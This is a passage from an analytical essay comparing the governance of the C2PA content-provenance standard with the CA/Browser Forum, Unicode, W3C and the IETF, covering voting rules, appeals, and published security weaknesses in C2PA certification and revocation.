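Perry had also expected the programme to charge fees, but in October 2026 C2PA's *FAQs* covered only the fees that issuers charge for certificates. The legal agreements provide for mediation and dispute resolution, but no decisions under them appear to be public, so a company that C2PA rejects can't compare its treatment with that of other companies.

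### Google on every side of the process

Google has a seat on the steering committee and issues C2PA certificates. One of its employees, Sherif Hanna, co-chairs the Conformance Task Force with Yogesh Deshpande of Arm and a third co-chair, who wrote the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach Level 2.

Hanna helped to announce that result. Lynch and Hanna (2025) wrote in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that a mobile app could then reach Level 2, the top level, only on Android, Google's own operating system. If the human rights group's volunteers carried iPhones, its app could not have reached that level, however carefully it was programmed. Lynch and Hanna added that Google was working with C2PA to define higher levels that would rely even more on hardware.

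Stigler thought industries would rather have control over who enters their market than cash, and this looks like that kind of control. But there is a good technical reason for the hardware rule. Anyone who copies a signing key can sign whatever they like, and a key is easier to copy from ordinary software. Other developers can also use the same Android functions. To judge this, an outsider would need to know who proposed the Level 2 requirements and whether Hanna stepped aside when the task force considered Google's application.

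Control of certification would matter more if Google's view of provenance prevailed. Lynch and Hanna want to classify media by whether they have verifiable proof of how they were made, instead of by whether they are AI-generated. Whoever controls certification would then decide which tools can give a picture that proof.

### What the 2026 security analysis found

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough outside check of C2PA, concluded in April that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. Eleven researchers wrote the paper, most of them at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. One works at the US National Security Agency, and another, Neal Krawetz, runs a photo-analysis service and has been evaluating C2PA since 2021.

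Golaszewski and colleagues examined version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of checking tools and version 0.1 of the conformance programme. They also modelled the protocol mathematically to find out what a signer and a checker can agree on when an attacker interferes between them. The two sides reliably agreed on the statements in a manifest but not on when it was signed. An attacker could replace the trusted timestamp without the checker noticing.

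They judged the system against five goals and concluded that it met none. C2PA itself claims two of them, that tools can detect tampering with a manifest and that they can detect changes to the protected parts of a file. The researchers added three more: signer and checker should agree on the time, certified tools should agree with one another, and tools should detect a change to any part of the file.

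The first two fail when a tool accepts a signature made with a key that its owner has already reported as compromised. C2PA could fairly answer that it never promised the last three, but that answer would not cover the first two.

In September 2025 Nikon suspended its C2PA service after the photographer Adam Horshack showed that a flaw in the Z6 III let the camera sign pictures it had not taken. He later got it to sign an AI-generated image. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that Nikon told customers it would invalidate every certificate it had issued for the service. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November. When they checked an AI image signed by the camera months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid.

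A second certified tool, Verifieddit, reported the same signature as invalid. Neither tool showed the revocation, so a reader who tried both would get contradictory answers and no explanation. The researchers found similar conflicts, including over whether AI had generated an image. They blame missing version numbers in manifests, rules that leave too much to each tool and a certification process that doesn't check source code.

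Horshack told PetaPixel that Nikon had done almost everything in its power, and asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source checking tool, to make it look for revoked certificates by default. The code for this already existed but was switched off in the tools. Whether Nikon's withdrawal of its certificates had any effect therefore depended on a default setting in a few widely used programs, and keeping that setting required no C2PA vote.

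The failures can also hurt honest users. An image from a pilot run by Arizona's secretary of state passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. Federal law requires officials to keep certain election records for 22 months.

### Certified without an examination

Golaszewski and colleagues found that C2PA certified products largely on the basis of companies' own statements, without examining how a product worked or reading its code. The programme also had no security requirements for tools that check signatures. This helps explain how two certified tools could disagree about one signature.

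The finding seems to conflict with C2PA's *FAQs*, which state that the programme "ensures" that products meet stringent requirements. SSL.com's guide likewise describes a technical and a security evaluation. These accounts are compatible if the evaluators read what a company has written about its product but never test the product. They could then catch a bad design, such as storing a signing key in an ordinary file, but not a mistake in the code or a safeguard that the company describes but hasn't built.

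A high assurance level doesn't prevent forgery either. In August 2026, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) showed forged credentials from a camera app certified at the top level. Two months later, C2PA's *FAQs* still stated that faking credentials would require breaking current cryptographic standards, which they called "infeasible". That is a reasonable description of the mathematics, but a forger doesn't need to break the cryptography if they can get a genuine device to sign a false picture.

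### The privacy argument for skipping checks

C2PA deliberately made revocation checks optional. Its specification allows only one method, the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which a tool queries the certificate issuer's server about a single certificate. The issuer learns that someone at a certain internet address is looking at a file signed with that certificate. These queries reveal more for photos from Google's phones, which use a new certificate for every image so that nobody can link two pictures by their keys. A query about one of those certificates would point to a single photograph.

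This is a serious risk for someone checking a leaked video of police violence. Golaszewski and colleagues accept the concern but argue that C2PA chose the wrong remedy. An issuer could instead publish a list of all the certificates it has revoked, though the specification forbids this. The tool would download the whole list and search it on the user's computer, so the issuer would never learn which file the user was checking.

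Their answer is convincing on privacy, though lists have drawbacks. Tools must download them regularly, and a system that issues a certificate for every photograph could produce long ones. Signing software could also obtain a certificate's status when it signs and store it in the manifest, so readers wouldn't have to contact the issuer. But a status from the day of signing can't reflect a problem that someone discovers a month later, as happened with Nikon.

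Strict checking would also harm honest photographers, because Nikon's revocation covered every picture that early users had signed, genuine or not. A reliable timestamp could let an issuer reject only signatures made after a key was stolen, but the researchers found that an attacker could replace the timestamp.

The researchers describe a similar conflict over location. C2PA allows signers to leave a photograph's GPS position outside the protected part of the file so that people can remove it later. The Pixel 10 Pro did this, and a certified checking tool then displayed a false location that the researchers had inserted. They suggest extra signatures as a safer way to allow removal.

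### What C2PA changed

In a February 2026 talk with the same title as the paper, Golaszewski and Krawetz (2026) were less critical, saying that C2PA achieved its limited goal of making tampering with a manifest detectable but that this wasn't enough to verify where a file came from. By April the team had concluded that revoked certificates defeated even that limited goal. The two conclusions are easier to reconcile if the first assumes that the signing key is still safe.

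C2PA had already adopted some of the team's suggestions in version 2.3 of its specification, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro also incorporated some. In announcing that version, C2PA mentioned changes to how tools validate data and detect tampering. Version 2.4 followed in April and addressed none of the remaining concerns, according to Golaszewski and colleagues. Its drafters may not have had time to deal with the final text of the team's paper, which appeared the same month, but they could have known of the findings from the February talk.

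C2PA does not appear to have replied publicly to the paper. Between the paper's publication and August 2026, C2PA's news page carried only a welcome to TikTok and an announcement of a new implementation guide. C2PA did adopt some of the researchers' suggestions, which shows that outside criticism can change the specification. But C2PA chose which criticisms to accept, and the researchers could not make it act on the others.

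### How browser makers overrule certificate issuers

C2PA's white paper names the CA/Browser Forum among the models for its trust list. The forum, founded in 2005, sets the minimum rules for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Unlike C2PA, it doesn't keep a trust list. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each keep their own and can refuse or remove a certificate issuer without the forum's consent.

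The forum divides its voters into certificate issuers and browser makers. Its bylaws require a ballot to win at least two thirds of the yes-or-no votes cast by issuers and more than half of those cast by browser makers. Unlike at C2PA, abstentions don't count as opposition. The forum publishes how each member voted. A company that both issues certificates and makes a browser gets only one vote. Google does both and votes only as a browser maker.

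The two groups have argued for years about how long a certificate should last. If a thief steals a website's key, the thief can use the certificate until it expires or browsers learn that it has been revoked. Revocation checks on the web have long been unreliable, partly because of the same privacy problem that affects C2PA. A shorter lifetime limits the damage even if nobody checks, but websites, which are the issuers' customers, then have the nuisance of replacing their certificates more often.

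In 2019 Google proposed, in ballot SC22, to cut the maximum lifetime of website certificates from 825 days to about 13 months. All seven browser makers that voted were in favour, but the certificate issuers voted 20 to 11 against, and it failed. Early in 2020, Apple announced that its devices would reject certificates issued from September that year if they lasted longer than 398 days. Google and Mozilla adopted the same limit. Issuers could hardly sell websites certificates that didn't work on iPhones, so the browser makers got the shorter limit within a year of losing the vote.

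Apple proposed the next reduction through the forum, whose members approved ballot SC-081v3 in April 2025. It cuts the maximum certificate lifetime in stages to 47 days by March 2029. The issuers voted 25 to 0 in favour, with five abstentions, and all four browser makers that voted supported it. The change was easier to accept because software that renews certificates automatically was common by then. But the issuers also knew from 2020 that Apple might go ahead even if they voted no, so a near-unanimous vote can reflect a good deal of pressure as well as agreement.

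The forum has moved in the direction Golaszewski and colleagues recommend too. In 2023 it made OCSP optional for issuers and required them to publish revocation lists. Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer of web certificates, shut down its OCSP service in 2025, giving privacy as a main reason.

### Did that power serve users?

In the dispute over certificate lifetimes, browser makers were probably closer to the public's interest than certificate issuers were. Browser makers lose users' trust if a fake banking site appears genuine, while issuers answer mainly to the websites that pay them. However, nobody can say how many attacks the shorter limits prevented.

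They also put most of the burden on others. A large company can automate its renewals, but a hospital with old equipment may have to replace certificates by hand or risk an outage. Website operators had no vote in the forum, and Apple didn't need their agreement in 2020. If Apple had chosen a limit that mainly helped its own business, the operators could have done little beyond complaining or turning to antitrust law.

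The case for browser makers' power is stronger when an issuer breaks the rules. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established issuer and forum member, after a series of compliance failures. Outsiders could judge the decision because issuers undergo independent audits, public logs record the certificates that browsers accept, and issuers have to explain their mistakes in public. C2PA can remove products and issuers from its lists, according to Perry and Scouten, but it has far less independent evidence for such a decision.

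### Who could play the browsers' part for media?

The role needs an organization whose refusal camera makers and AI companies could not ignore, and which is harmed when the public is deceived. Large social platforms are big enough to meet the first requirement. Google, for instance, could refuse to show YouTube's "captured with a camera" label on videos from products that hadn't passed an outside test. But platforms often remove credentials from uploads, and several also sell the AI tools whose output the credentials are supposed to identify.

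News agencies have better incentives, since a forged photograph directly damages their reputation. If the largest agencies agreed to accept camera credentials only from makers that submitted to independent tests, Canon, Nikon and Sony would have good reason to comply. The agencies would have to set this rule as customers, because news organisations have too few votes in C2PA to impose it there. They would have little leverage over companies that make phones or image generators, which sell mostly to other customers.

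Apple is another candidate. Perry described C2PA as including all the major technology companies except Apple, so Apple could decide how iPhones display credentials without persuading the steering committee. It could require revocation checks, as it insisted on shorter lifetimes for web certificates. It could also favour its own cameras, and the human rights group would have no vote on that decision either.

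Public authorities could provide a check that doesn't depend on a company's commercial interests. C2PA's white paper cites the European Union's trust list as another model. An accredited body assesses providers of digital signatures, and national supervisors then decide which ones qualify for the list. The danger of using this model for media is that a government could exclude an app that people use to film its police.

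Copying the CA/Browser Forum's two groups of voters would be harder. C2PA could give separate votes to those who sign media and those who check it, and require both groups to approve changes to the certification rules. Adobe, Google and Microsoft do both, so they would have to choose a side, as Google does in the forum. The checking side would also need enough members that sell neither cameras nor AI models to outvote these companies. Short certificate lifetimes wouldn't transfer easily either. A website presents a current certificate at each visit, but someone may need to verify a photograph's origin ten years after the camera signed it, which depends on a timestamp that nobody can replace.

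## Comparing with Unicode and W3C

Adobe, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley cast most of the votes in the technical committee of the Unicode Consortium, which assigns a number to each written character so that computers can exchange text. This group is smaller and more corporate than C2PA's steering committee, yet it has approved scripts for communities too small to affect any company's sales. W3C, the web standards body, gives every member an equal vote, but browser makers still took control of its best-known standard, HTML.

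### Who votes at Unicode

Full members have one vote each in Unicode's technical committees, and supporting members have half a vote. The Unicode Consortium's *Draft Minutes of UTC Meeting 188* (2026) list eight full members in July 2026, all companies: Adobe, Airbnb, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and the translation firm Translated. The four supporting members were India's IT ministry, the state government of Tamil Nadu, Stanford and Berkeley. Companies therefore had eight of the ten votes, and any two of them had as many votes as the governments and universities combined.

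Most of these members rarely attend. A member counts as regular if it came to three of the last five meetings, and only the five organisations named above did. The Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 181* (2024) list the same five. Together they have 4.5 votes, and half of that is a quorum, so two companies and Berkeley can make a decision.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Technical Group Procedures* (2024) allows a proposal to pass without a vote if no voting delegate objects. If a delegate objects, the proposal needs more yes votes than no votes, and abstentions don't count. So, unlike at C2PA, three companies can't block a text by withholding their support. If the four regularly attending companies split evenly, Berkeley's half vote decides.

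The companies have more control over who runs the committees. Only full members elect the board, which appoints each committee's chair and vice-chairs every year. MultiLingual's *Unicode Welcomes New Board Members* reported that full members had unanimously elected directors from Airbnb and Apple and renewed the terms of two from Adobe and Salesforce. In 2022 the consortium abolished its class of institutional members, who also had votes. The Unicode Consortium's list of every voting member since 1991 includes the governments of India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Oman. It includes no African government, although African scripts regularly come before the committee.

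### How an outsider gets a script encoded

Anyone can send Unicode a proposal, but its technical committee has no duty to consider it or reply. A working group that includes outside experts first looks at factors such as how widely people use a proposed script and whether its inventors are still changing it, then makes a recommendation to the committee. If the committee agrees, it provisionally assigns each character a name and a number. Specialists work out how software should handle the characters, for example when sorting words or breaking lines, and the committee chooses which version of the standard will include them.

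Outsiders can follow much of this from the published minutes and an automatically generated list of open tasks, which the Unicode Consortium (2026) updated in November. They can also comment through a public form. But the minutes can be slow to appear. In July 2026 the official responsible apologised for the delay in posting the approved minutes of five earlier meetings.

Some outsiders get their proposals adopted. The Unicode Consortium's *Draft Minutes of UTC Meeting 149* (2016) record that Rayouf Alhumedhi and her co-authors presented their proposal for a headscarf emoji to the committee. Alhumedhi, the first-named author, was a 15-year-old schoolgirl, and the emoji appeared the following year.

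Proposals for small scripts tend to move more slowly. In November 2024 the committee set aside space in its plans for Koré Sébèli, a recently invented West African script. In July 2026 it deferred the next step because the proposal called the small letters "lowercase" instead of "small letter", the usual Unicode term. It held back two other scripts until someone could clarify the intellectual property rights. It provisionally approved a sign for the ancient Indian script Brahmi four years after it was proposed, because experts first had to check that fonts and other software could handle it.

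The minutes don't record a commercial objection as the cause of any of these delays. Labour seems to be the bigger constraint. The committee left many characters with provisional numbers off the draft list for the next version because it wasn't sure how much work they would create.

Unicode also needs the agreement of national standards bodies. Since about 1990 it has kept its character list synchronized with an ISO standard, ISO/IEC 10646. In 2026 an ISO working group decided to remove the Indian script Chisoi from the next edition, so Unicode postponed the script's 40 characters from version 18 to version 19. One Unicode participant called such late removals highly disruptive.

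The two sides are now discussing a new agency to maintain the shared list, and China and India have questioned how much weight Unicode would have in it. *Response to MA Position Statements, and Additional Comments on Proposed Draft ToR* (Constable and Leroy, 2025) defends, on Unicode's behalf, a "bicameral" model in which Unicode would have one voice, the national representatives would vote as a group, and a new character would need the approval of both. China also asked who could appeal if an advisory body's recommendations were repeatedly rejected. Constable and Leroy replied that they knew of no such case. Their reply doesn't give anyone a right of appeal.

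### Decisions that bind later votes

A Unicode committee can limit what its future majorities may do. It can turn a decision into a precedent if at least twice as many votes are cast for the motion as against it, and can then change that precedent only by the same margin. Stability policies are even harder to change. Voting members can ask for a new policy or a change to an existing one, but either requires unanimous agreement among the chief executive, the chief technical officer and the committee chairs.

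The best-known of these policies, in the Unicode Consortium's *Stability Policy for the Unicode Standard*, is never to move or remove a character once it is encoded. Software companies need this promise because people expect to open old documents. It also protects small communities, since no later majority can delete their letters.

The promise also preserves mistakes. In 2001 Cambodia formally objected to the way Unicode and ISO had encoded Khmer two years earlier. The two bodies could advise against using some of the characters, but they could not replace the encoding with the one Cambodia wanted.

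Stability also disadvantages some languages that came late to computing. Software can store an accented letter either as one character or as a plain letter followed by an accent, and a process called normalization converts equivalent spellings to the same form. Adding a single character for a combination that people can already write could disrupt text that has already been normalized, so the Unicode Consortium limits such additions. French é has its own character because older computer standards gave it one. A Yoruba e with both a dot below and a tone mark has no single character, and some fonts still misplace the marks.

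### Did low stakes make it easy?

The simplest explanation for Unicode's fairly good record with small languages is that its members gave up little by supporting them. A company that votes for a new script doesn't have to supply a font or keyboard for it. Two brothers in Guinea invented the Adlam alphabet for the Fulani language, and Unicode encoded it in 2016, but Windows didn't support it until 2019. Encoding a script protects non-members but requires very little of voting members, so it is weak evidence that Unicode can overrule its voting members.

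Large members have used their influence when a character mattered to their products. In 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that Apple, with Microsoft's support, had persuaded the committee not to make a rifle an emoji. Many users may have welcomed the decision, but it suggests that the companies would not be as relaxed about a proposal they disliked as they are about minority scripts.

The companies' indifference removed an obstacle, but small communities still needed someone with the time and training to prepare a proposal. The Script Encoding Initiative, a Berkeley project that the linguist Deborah Anderson started in 2002, did much of this work and has helped to get more than 100 scripts into Unicode. Its specialists know how to turn a community's books and handwriting into a proposal that engineers will accept, and Berkeley has a vote.

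A specialist working for photographers or human rights groups would face more resistance at C2PA than Berkeley's linguists do at Unicode, because requiring platforms to preserve manifests would cost several steering members money.

### One vote each at W3C

Each W3C member has one vote, so Google has no more votes than a small charity. Companies under common ownership share a vote. Members vote on proposals to set up working groups and on finished specifications. They also elect the Advisory Board, which looks after W3C's procedures, and most of the Technical Architecture Group, which looks after the overall design of the web. Associations can join too, but they can send only their paid staff and up to four other people, unless W3C's own staff allow more (W3C, 2023).

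Working groups settle most technical content by consensus rather than by vote. At W3C, consensus means that a substantial number of people support a decision and nobody maintains an objection. David Singer of Apple described W3C as "a consensus organization, not a voting-majority one" in an email about voting procedures.

W3C working groups publish their drafts and hold most of their discussions in public, so non-members can follow an argument and reply while it is still going on. W3C (2018) already required review by members and the public, as well as evidence that developers had implemented a specification and that their products worked together. By contrast, C2PA does not open its unpublished drafts to the public.

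W3C members have equal votes, but perhaps few use them. W3C has several hundred members, and Jia (2025), in *2025 Process Document operational*, told them that they had approved the current rulebook with 23 votes in support.

### Who decides objections now

Even an individual can file a formal objection to a W3C decision. For most of W3C's history, unresolved objections went to its Director, Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, or to staff acting for him. According to W3C's account of its search for a replacement, this applied to any decision, however broad its support. An outsider therefore needed to persuade only one person, who didn't owe his position to the members' votes, but the outcome depended heavily on his judgement.

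In 2021 Wendy Seltzer of W3C's staff announced a trial of a W3C Council made up of the chief executive, the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group. W3C (2023) acknowledges that a significant backlog of objections had built up by August 2022, when the Advisory Board asked staff to process them in parallel. New rules in 2023 made the Council permanent and ended the Director's role.

Staff now try to broker an agreement first. If they fail, they write a report and the Council decides. In one of its examples, W3C concedes that staff are not neutral when the objection concerns a charter they proposed. W3C can skip the full procedure if staff recommend an answer and everyone eligible to sit on the Council accepts it.

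W3C has since added a stage for discussing draft charters, partly to reduce objections (W3C, 2025). According to PPC Land's *W3C streamlines web standards process with major document updates*, the drafts must go through wide review, and every issue filed must be formally resolved. Staff can refuse a member's request to start this stage if they think the proposal is immature or outside W3C's mission.

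This gives a dissenter more recourse than C2PA's procedural appeals do. But members elect most of the Council, and many of those elected work for large technology companies. Some objections will require those people to rule against their own employers or step aside.

The largest companies do sometimes lose. In 2022, in one of the last big decisions under the old system, W3C approved a standard for digital identifiers that don't need a central registry, overruling objections from Apple, Google and Mozilla. But W3C could not make the three companies build the standard into their browsers.

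### Reviews for people outside the room

Before a specification can become a candidate for approval, its working group has to seek reviews of accessibility, privacy, security, support for different languages and fit with the rest of the web. The group usually starts by answering a questionnaire, with questions such as what a new feature would reveal to a website and whether the site needs that information. Specialist groups then read the draft and raise problems in public. The working group is expected to address the serious ones before the draft can advance, and a reviewer who is still unhappy can file a formal objection.

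These reviews don't catch everything. An early W3C specification for letting websites read a device's battery level treated the privacy risk as minimal. In 2015, researchers showed that precise readings could identify a visitor for a short time, even after the visitor cleared their cookies. Mozilla later stopped websites from using the feature in Firefox.

Still, the reviews give specialists a formal chance to look for harm before members finalize a text. At C2PA, the privacy risk of revocation checks and the security risk of skipping them would have been obvious subjects for such a review.

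### The fight over copy protection

Film studios generally insist that streaming services use copy protection. Browsers once relied on plug-ins such as Flash and Silverlight for this. In 2012, engineers from Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), which let a web page pass messages between a decryption module in the browser and the streaming service's licence server. The module receives a key and decrypts the film without giving the page or the viewer an unprotected copy. The standard covers the messages, but the module's design can stay secret.

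This secrecy worried security researchers because section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets companies sue people who bypass copy protection, even if they never copy a film. A researcher who found a dangerous flaw in a module on millions of computers might therefore risk a lawsuit by investigating or explaining it.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, joined W3C in 2013 to oppose this work. It eventually offered to accept EME if members promised not to use such laws against people who bypassed the protection for otherwise lawful reasons, such as reporting a security flaw or adapting a video for disabled viewers. EFF modelled the promise on W3C's patent policy, which requires members to give up some rights to sue.

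The members could not agree on the promise, and W3C's leaders declined to make it a condition of publishing EME. W3C instead recommended that companies protect researchers. Berners-Lee approved publication in July 2017. EFF then won the support of the 5% of members needed to force a vote, in the first such appeal in W3C's history.

In the vote, 108 members supported publication, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. About three in five members did not vote. W3C released the totals but not each member's vote, so outsiders can't tell how much of the majority came from browser makers, studios and streaming services. W3C published the standard on 18 September 2017, and EFF resigned the same day.

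W3C had a reasonable case for publishing EME. The main browsers already supported it, so refusing to publish it would not have removed copy protection from the web, and many people considered it safer than the old plug-ins. But neither reason explains why W3C could not also protect researchers. Its patent policy shows that members will sometimes give up legal rights in return for a standard.

The difference probably lies in who benefits. Under the patent policy, each company gives up some possible income but can use everyone else's essential patents for free. The promise to researchers would have required media companies to give up a means of legal action, mostly for the benefit of people outside the membership. The same caution applies to C2PA's royalty-free patent terms, since most members gain from those too.

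EME won 108 of the 185 votes cast at W3C, or 58%, so it would have failed under C2PA's three-quarters rule. Researchers would not necessarily do better at C2PA, though, because the same rule would let just over a quarter of the voters defeat a promise to protect researchers, and no digital rights group sits on C2PA's steering committee.

### When the browser makers left

In the early 2000s W3C was developing XHTML 2, a new language for web pages that would not work with many existing pages. At a W3C workshop in June 2004, Mozilla and Opera proposed extending ordinary HTML instead. W3C's staff and members preferred to continue with XHTML 2. Within days, people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera had started a separate group, the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG), to extend HTML without W3C.

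They could leave because an HTML standard has little effect unless browsers follow it. In 2007 W3C changed course and adopted WHATWG's text as the starting point for HTML5. The partnership broke down a few years later because WHATWG wanted to update a single text continuously, while W3C wanted to publish finished versions. The two bodies maintained competing standards for several years, and browser makers mostly followed WHATWG's.

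In May 2019 W3C agreed to stop publishing its own versions of HTML and the DOM (the standard for how programs read and change a page) and to leave both to WHATWG. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla make up WHATWG's steering group. Anyone can publicly propose a change for free, but a new feature normally needs support from at least two implementers, which for HTML usually means browser makers. W3C can still review and endorse periodic snapshots, but browsers follow WHATWG's text even if W3C withholds its endorsement.

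The original split is hard to call capture. The browser makers wanted to keep old pages working, which was good for nearly everyone who used the web, and W3C abandoned XHTML 2 in 2009. But they could have left just as easily to escape a privacy rule that cost them money.

In provenance, the large platforms are best placed to make a similar threat. If C2PA required them to preserve manifests, Google, Meta and TikTok could stop displaying Content Credentials or write a looser specification elsewhere. A photographer's camera would still sign each picture, but fewer viewers would see the record. The BBC could also leave, but it couldn't take the platforms' users with it. A threat from the platforms could therefore block even a proposal with enough votes to pass.

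### Five points of comparison

| | Unicode | W3C | C2PA | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Organisations and individuals anywhere that support the standard | Organisations that accept the terms and pay; outside experts by invitation | Parties with a direct interest, if the steering committee approves | Companies, academics, non-profits and public bodies, in separate classes |
| Who votes | Full members, and supporting members with half a vote | Every member, with one vote each | Paying members in working groups; only steering members on final approval | Companies with at least ten staff, and qualifying academics |
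| What is public | Technical committee minutes, open tasks and public comments | Drafts and most working-group discussions, but not members' individual votes by default | Published specifications, and other material that members agree to release | Work in open groups; MLPerf reviews are confidential |
| Who can appeal | Voting members, ultimately to the board | Anyone can object; members can also force a vote on some decisions | Members, on procedure only; against the steering committee, only its own members | Companies that submit results can challenge one another's; no general appeal is published |
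| Who reviews harm to outsiders | No dedicated group, but national bodies in ISO can refuse new characters | Specialist groups, before approval | C2PA has studied possible harms itself, but its charter requires no review | No required review is published |

Unicode is weaker on appeals than its record might suggest. A community that dislikes how the committee encoded its script has to find a voting member to take up its case, or persuade its national standards body to object through ISO. C2PA has no equivalent of the ISO route, since no outside body has to agree before its specifications become final.

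MLCommons' open working groups resemble W3C's, but MLCommons has not published an equivalent of W3C's privacy reviews, which can delay a specification until its authors respond.

C2PA could adopt W3C's privacy and security reviews without changing who sits on its steering committee. These reviews would be most useful to the human rights group that wants to protect people who film abuses if reviewers from outside the membership could publish their concerns and the committee had to answer them publicly before it voted. The committee could still reject their advice, as W3C rejected EFF's compromise.

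## Comparing with the IETF

W3C's members can outvote a reviewer who finds harm in a draft. The IETF, which writes the internet's core protocols, has no members, and its working groups are supposed to answer a serious technical objection even if only one person raises it. Outsiders' objections would therefore get more consideration there than at C2PA, but no company has to use the resulting standard or wait for it. In October 2026, while an IETF group was still debating how websites should refuse AI training, four large AI companies announced that they would support a signal the group had not yet considered.

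### Drafts, directors and a random draw

People take part in the IETF as individuals, whoever employs them. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, read its archive or submit a proposal, called an Internet-Draft. If the group adopts the draft, participants revise it in public until the chair thinks it is finished and issues a "last call" for remaining objections. The group's area director then reviews the text, the whole IETF gets its own last call, and a steering group of all the area directors decides whether to approve it. The area directors record ballot positions, and any one of them can hold up a document until its authors deal with a problem. Approved texts become RFCs ("Request for Comments"), a numbered series that also includes policy statements and advice.

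A nominating committee chooses the area directors, who appoint the working-group chairs. The organisers draw the committee's ten voting members at random from volunteers with a record of recent participation, and skip anyone whose employer already has two places. They announce the method in advance and use public numbers, such as lottery results, as its random input, so anyone can check the draw.

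A company can improve its odds by persuading more staff to volunteer. If 30 of 150 volunteers worked for the same company, it would have about a 90% chance of at least one place and more than a 60% chance of two. But two votes out of ten aren't enough to choose a director. A separate board must also confirm each choice, whereas C2PA's steering committee approves its own chair.

Someone who thinks an IETF chair has made a mistake can complain to the chair, then to the area director, then to the steering group, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board, a separate committee that advises on the internet's overall design. A complaint that the rules themselves are unfair can then go to the trustees of the Internet Society, the non-profit that supports the IETF. Even outsiders can appeal IETF decisions on technical as well as procedural grounds, whereas C2PA members can appeal only on procedure.

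### One objection against a hundred supporters

The IETF's motto since 1992 has been "rough consensus and running code". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014, RFC 7282) explains what rough consensus should mean. The IETF community endorsed its principles, but the document doesn't change the formal rules. Under these principles, chairs should look for unanswered objections instead of counting supporters. At meetings they may ask people to hum for or against an idea, which gives a sense of the room without producing a number that looks like a result. Final decisions should be made on the mailing list.

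Suppose an IETF group were writing rules for checking a photograph's signature, and its draft required the revocation queries that C2PA made optional. A hundred participants write that the draft is ready. An engineer from a small human rights group replies that these queries would let certificate issuers see who was checking a sensitive video. If nobody answers her objection, the chair can't declare rough consensus. Resnick gives a similar example, in which a few people warn that a protocol will congest the network and a hundred others reply only that they support it.

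The group must answer the engineer's objection, but it doesn't have to agree with her. It could switch to published lists of revoked certificates, which would remove the objection. It could also accept that the risk is real, explain why undetected forgeries would be worse, and go ahead anyway. It would still have to answer her point if she stopped coming to meetings. Under C2PA's agreement, the test is whether opposition is "sustained", which favours whoever can afford to keep attending.

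A chair could get this wrong in several ways. If the engineer gives up and writes "do what you want", the chair might record agreement where Resnick would see only capitulation. The chair might accept "browsers have always done it this way" as an answer, although it doesn't address what the issuer learns. A chair who knows little about surveillance might also treat the engineer's point as a matter of taste. The engineer could appeal, but that takes time and confidence, and the people hearing the appeal would also rely on their own judgement.

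Resnick's more controversial example has five people in favour and a hundred against. A participant wants a protocol to use an algorithm that runs well on a particular company's hardware. The other experts consider it but prefer the established algorithm. The participant then gets a hundred people, mostly colleagues, to post messages of support. The chair asks each of them for new information, gets none and goes ahead with the established algorithm. Packing a mailing list is therefore pointless, provided that the chair can tell an informed objection from a recruited one and is willing to say so. Resnick conceded that an appeal in such a case would be incredibly hard to settle, and complained that much of what the IETF did had become "indistinguishable from voting".

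### Refusing governments and banks

People usually cite a series of policy statements as evidence that this process resists powerful interests. In 1999, as telephone calls began to move onto the internet, the IETF debated whether to build wiretapping functions into its protocols. American law already required telephone companies to make their networks tappable. In 2000, the IETF's leaders declined in RFC 2804 to consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards, because laws differ between countries and the added complexity would make protocols less secure.

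The policy kept wiretapping functions out of later IETF standards, but networks still included them. Equipment makers still had customers who were legally required to support interception, so Cisco published its own design for it in 2004, and telecoms bodies such as the European institute ETSI wrote standards for it.

RFC 7258 went further in 2014, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American and British surveillance. It classified mass monitoring as an attack and told protocol designers to be ready to explain how they had considered it. Several later protocols hide more from anyone watching the network. TLS 1.3, the 2018 version of the protocol that protects connections to websites, encrypts the site's certificate and drops a method that let anyone who obtained the site's key decrypt traffic recorded earlier. Other standards encrypt the lookups that turn a site's name into an address.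 QUIC, a newer way of carrying web traffic, hides much of the information about a connection that network operators used to see.

Dropping the older key-exchange method from TLS hurt some large companies. Banks had relied on it to inspect traffic inside their data centres using copies of their own servers' keys, which helped them trace fraud and faults. In 2016 a banking industry group asked the TLS working group to keep the method, and over the next two years other participants proposed optional ways to allow the same inspection. None of the proposals won consensus, and the IETF published TLS 1.3 without them. ETSI soon published a variant for companies that wanted to keep inspecting their traffic.

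This is good evidence that money alone isn't enough to win an argument at the IETF. However, the banks came late, and browser makers and big web companies were mostly on the other side. Google had designed the first version of QUIC. Encryption keeps governments and network operators from reading what people send to Google, but Google can still read much of it. The policy's success is therefore weaker evidence of how the IETF would treat a rule the largest platforms disliked.

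RFC 8890, published in 2020, addresses that case more directly. The Internet Architecture Board argued in it that when interests conflict, the IETF should favour end users, meaning the people who depend on the internet, over the companies that run it. The RFC is the board's advice rather than a rule adopted by the whole IETF, and it's hard to name a protocol feature that exists because of it. Its practical use is in debate, where participants can cite it and ask who benefits. It helps less when end users disagree with one another, a problem faced by a group that its author, Mark Nottingham, later co-chaired.

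### Who can afford to take part

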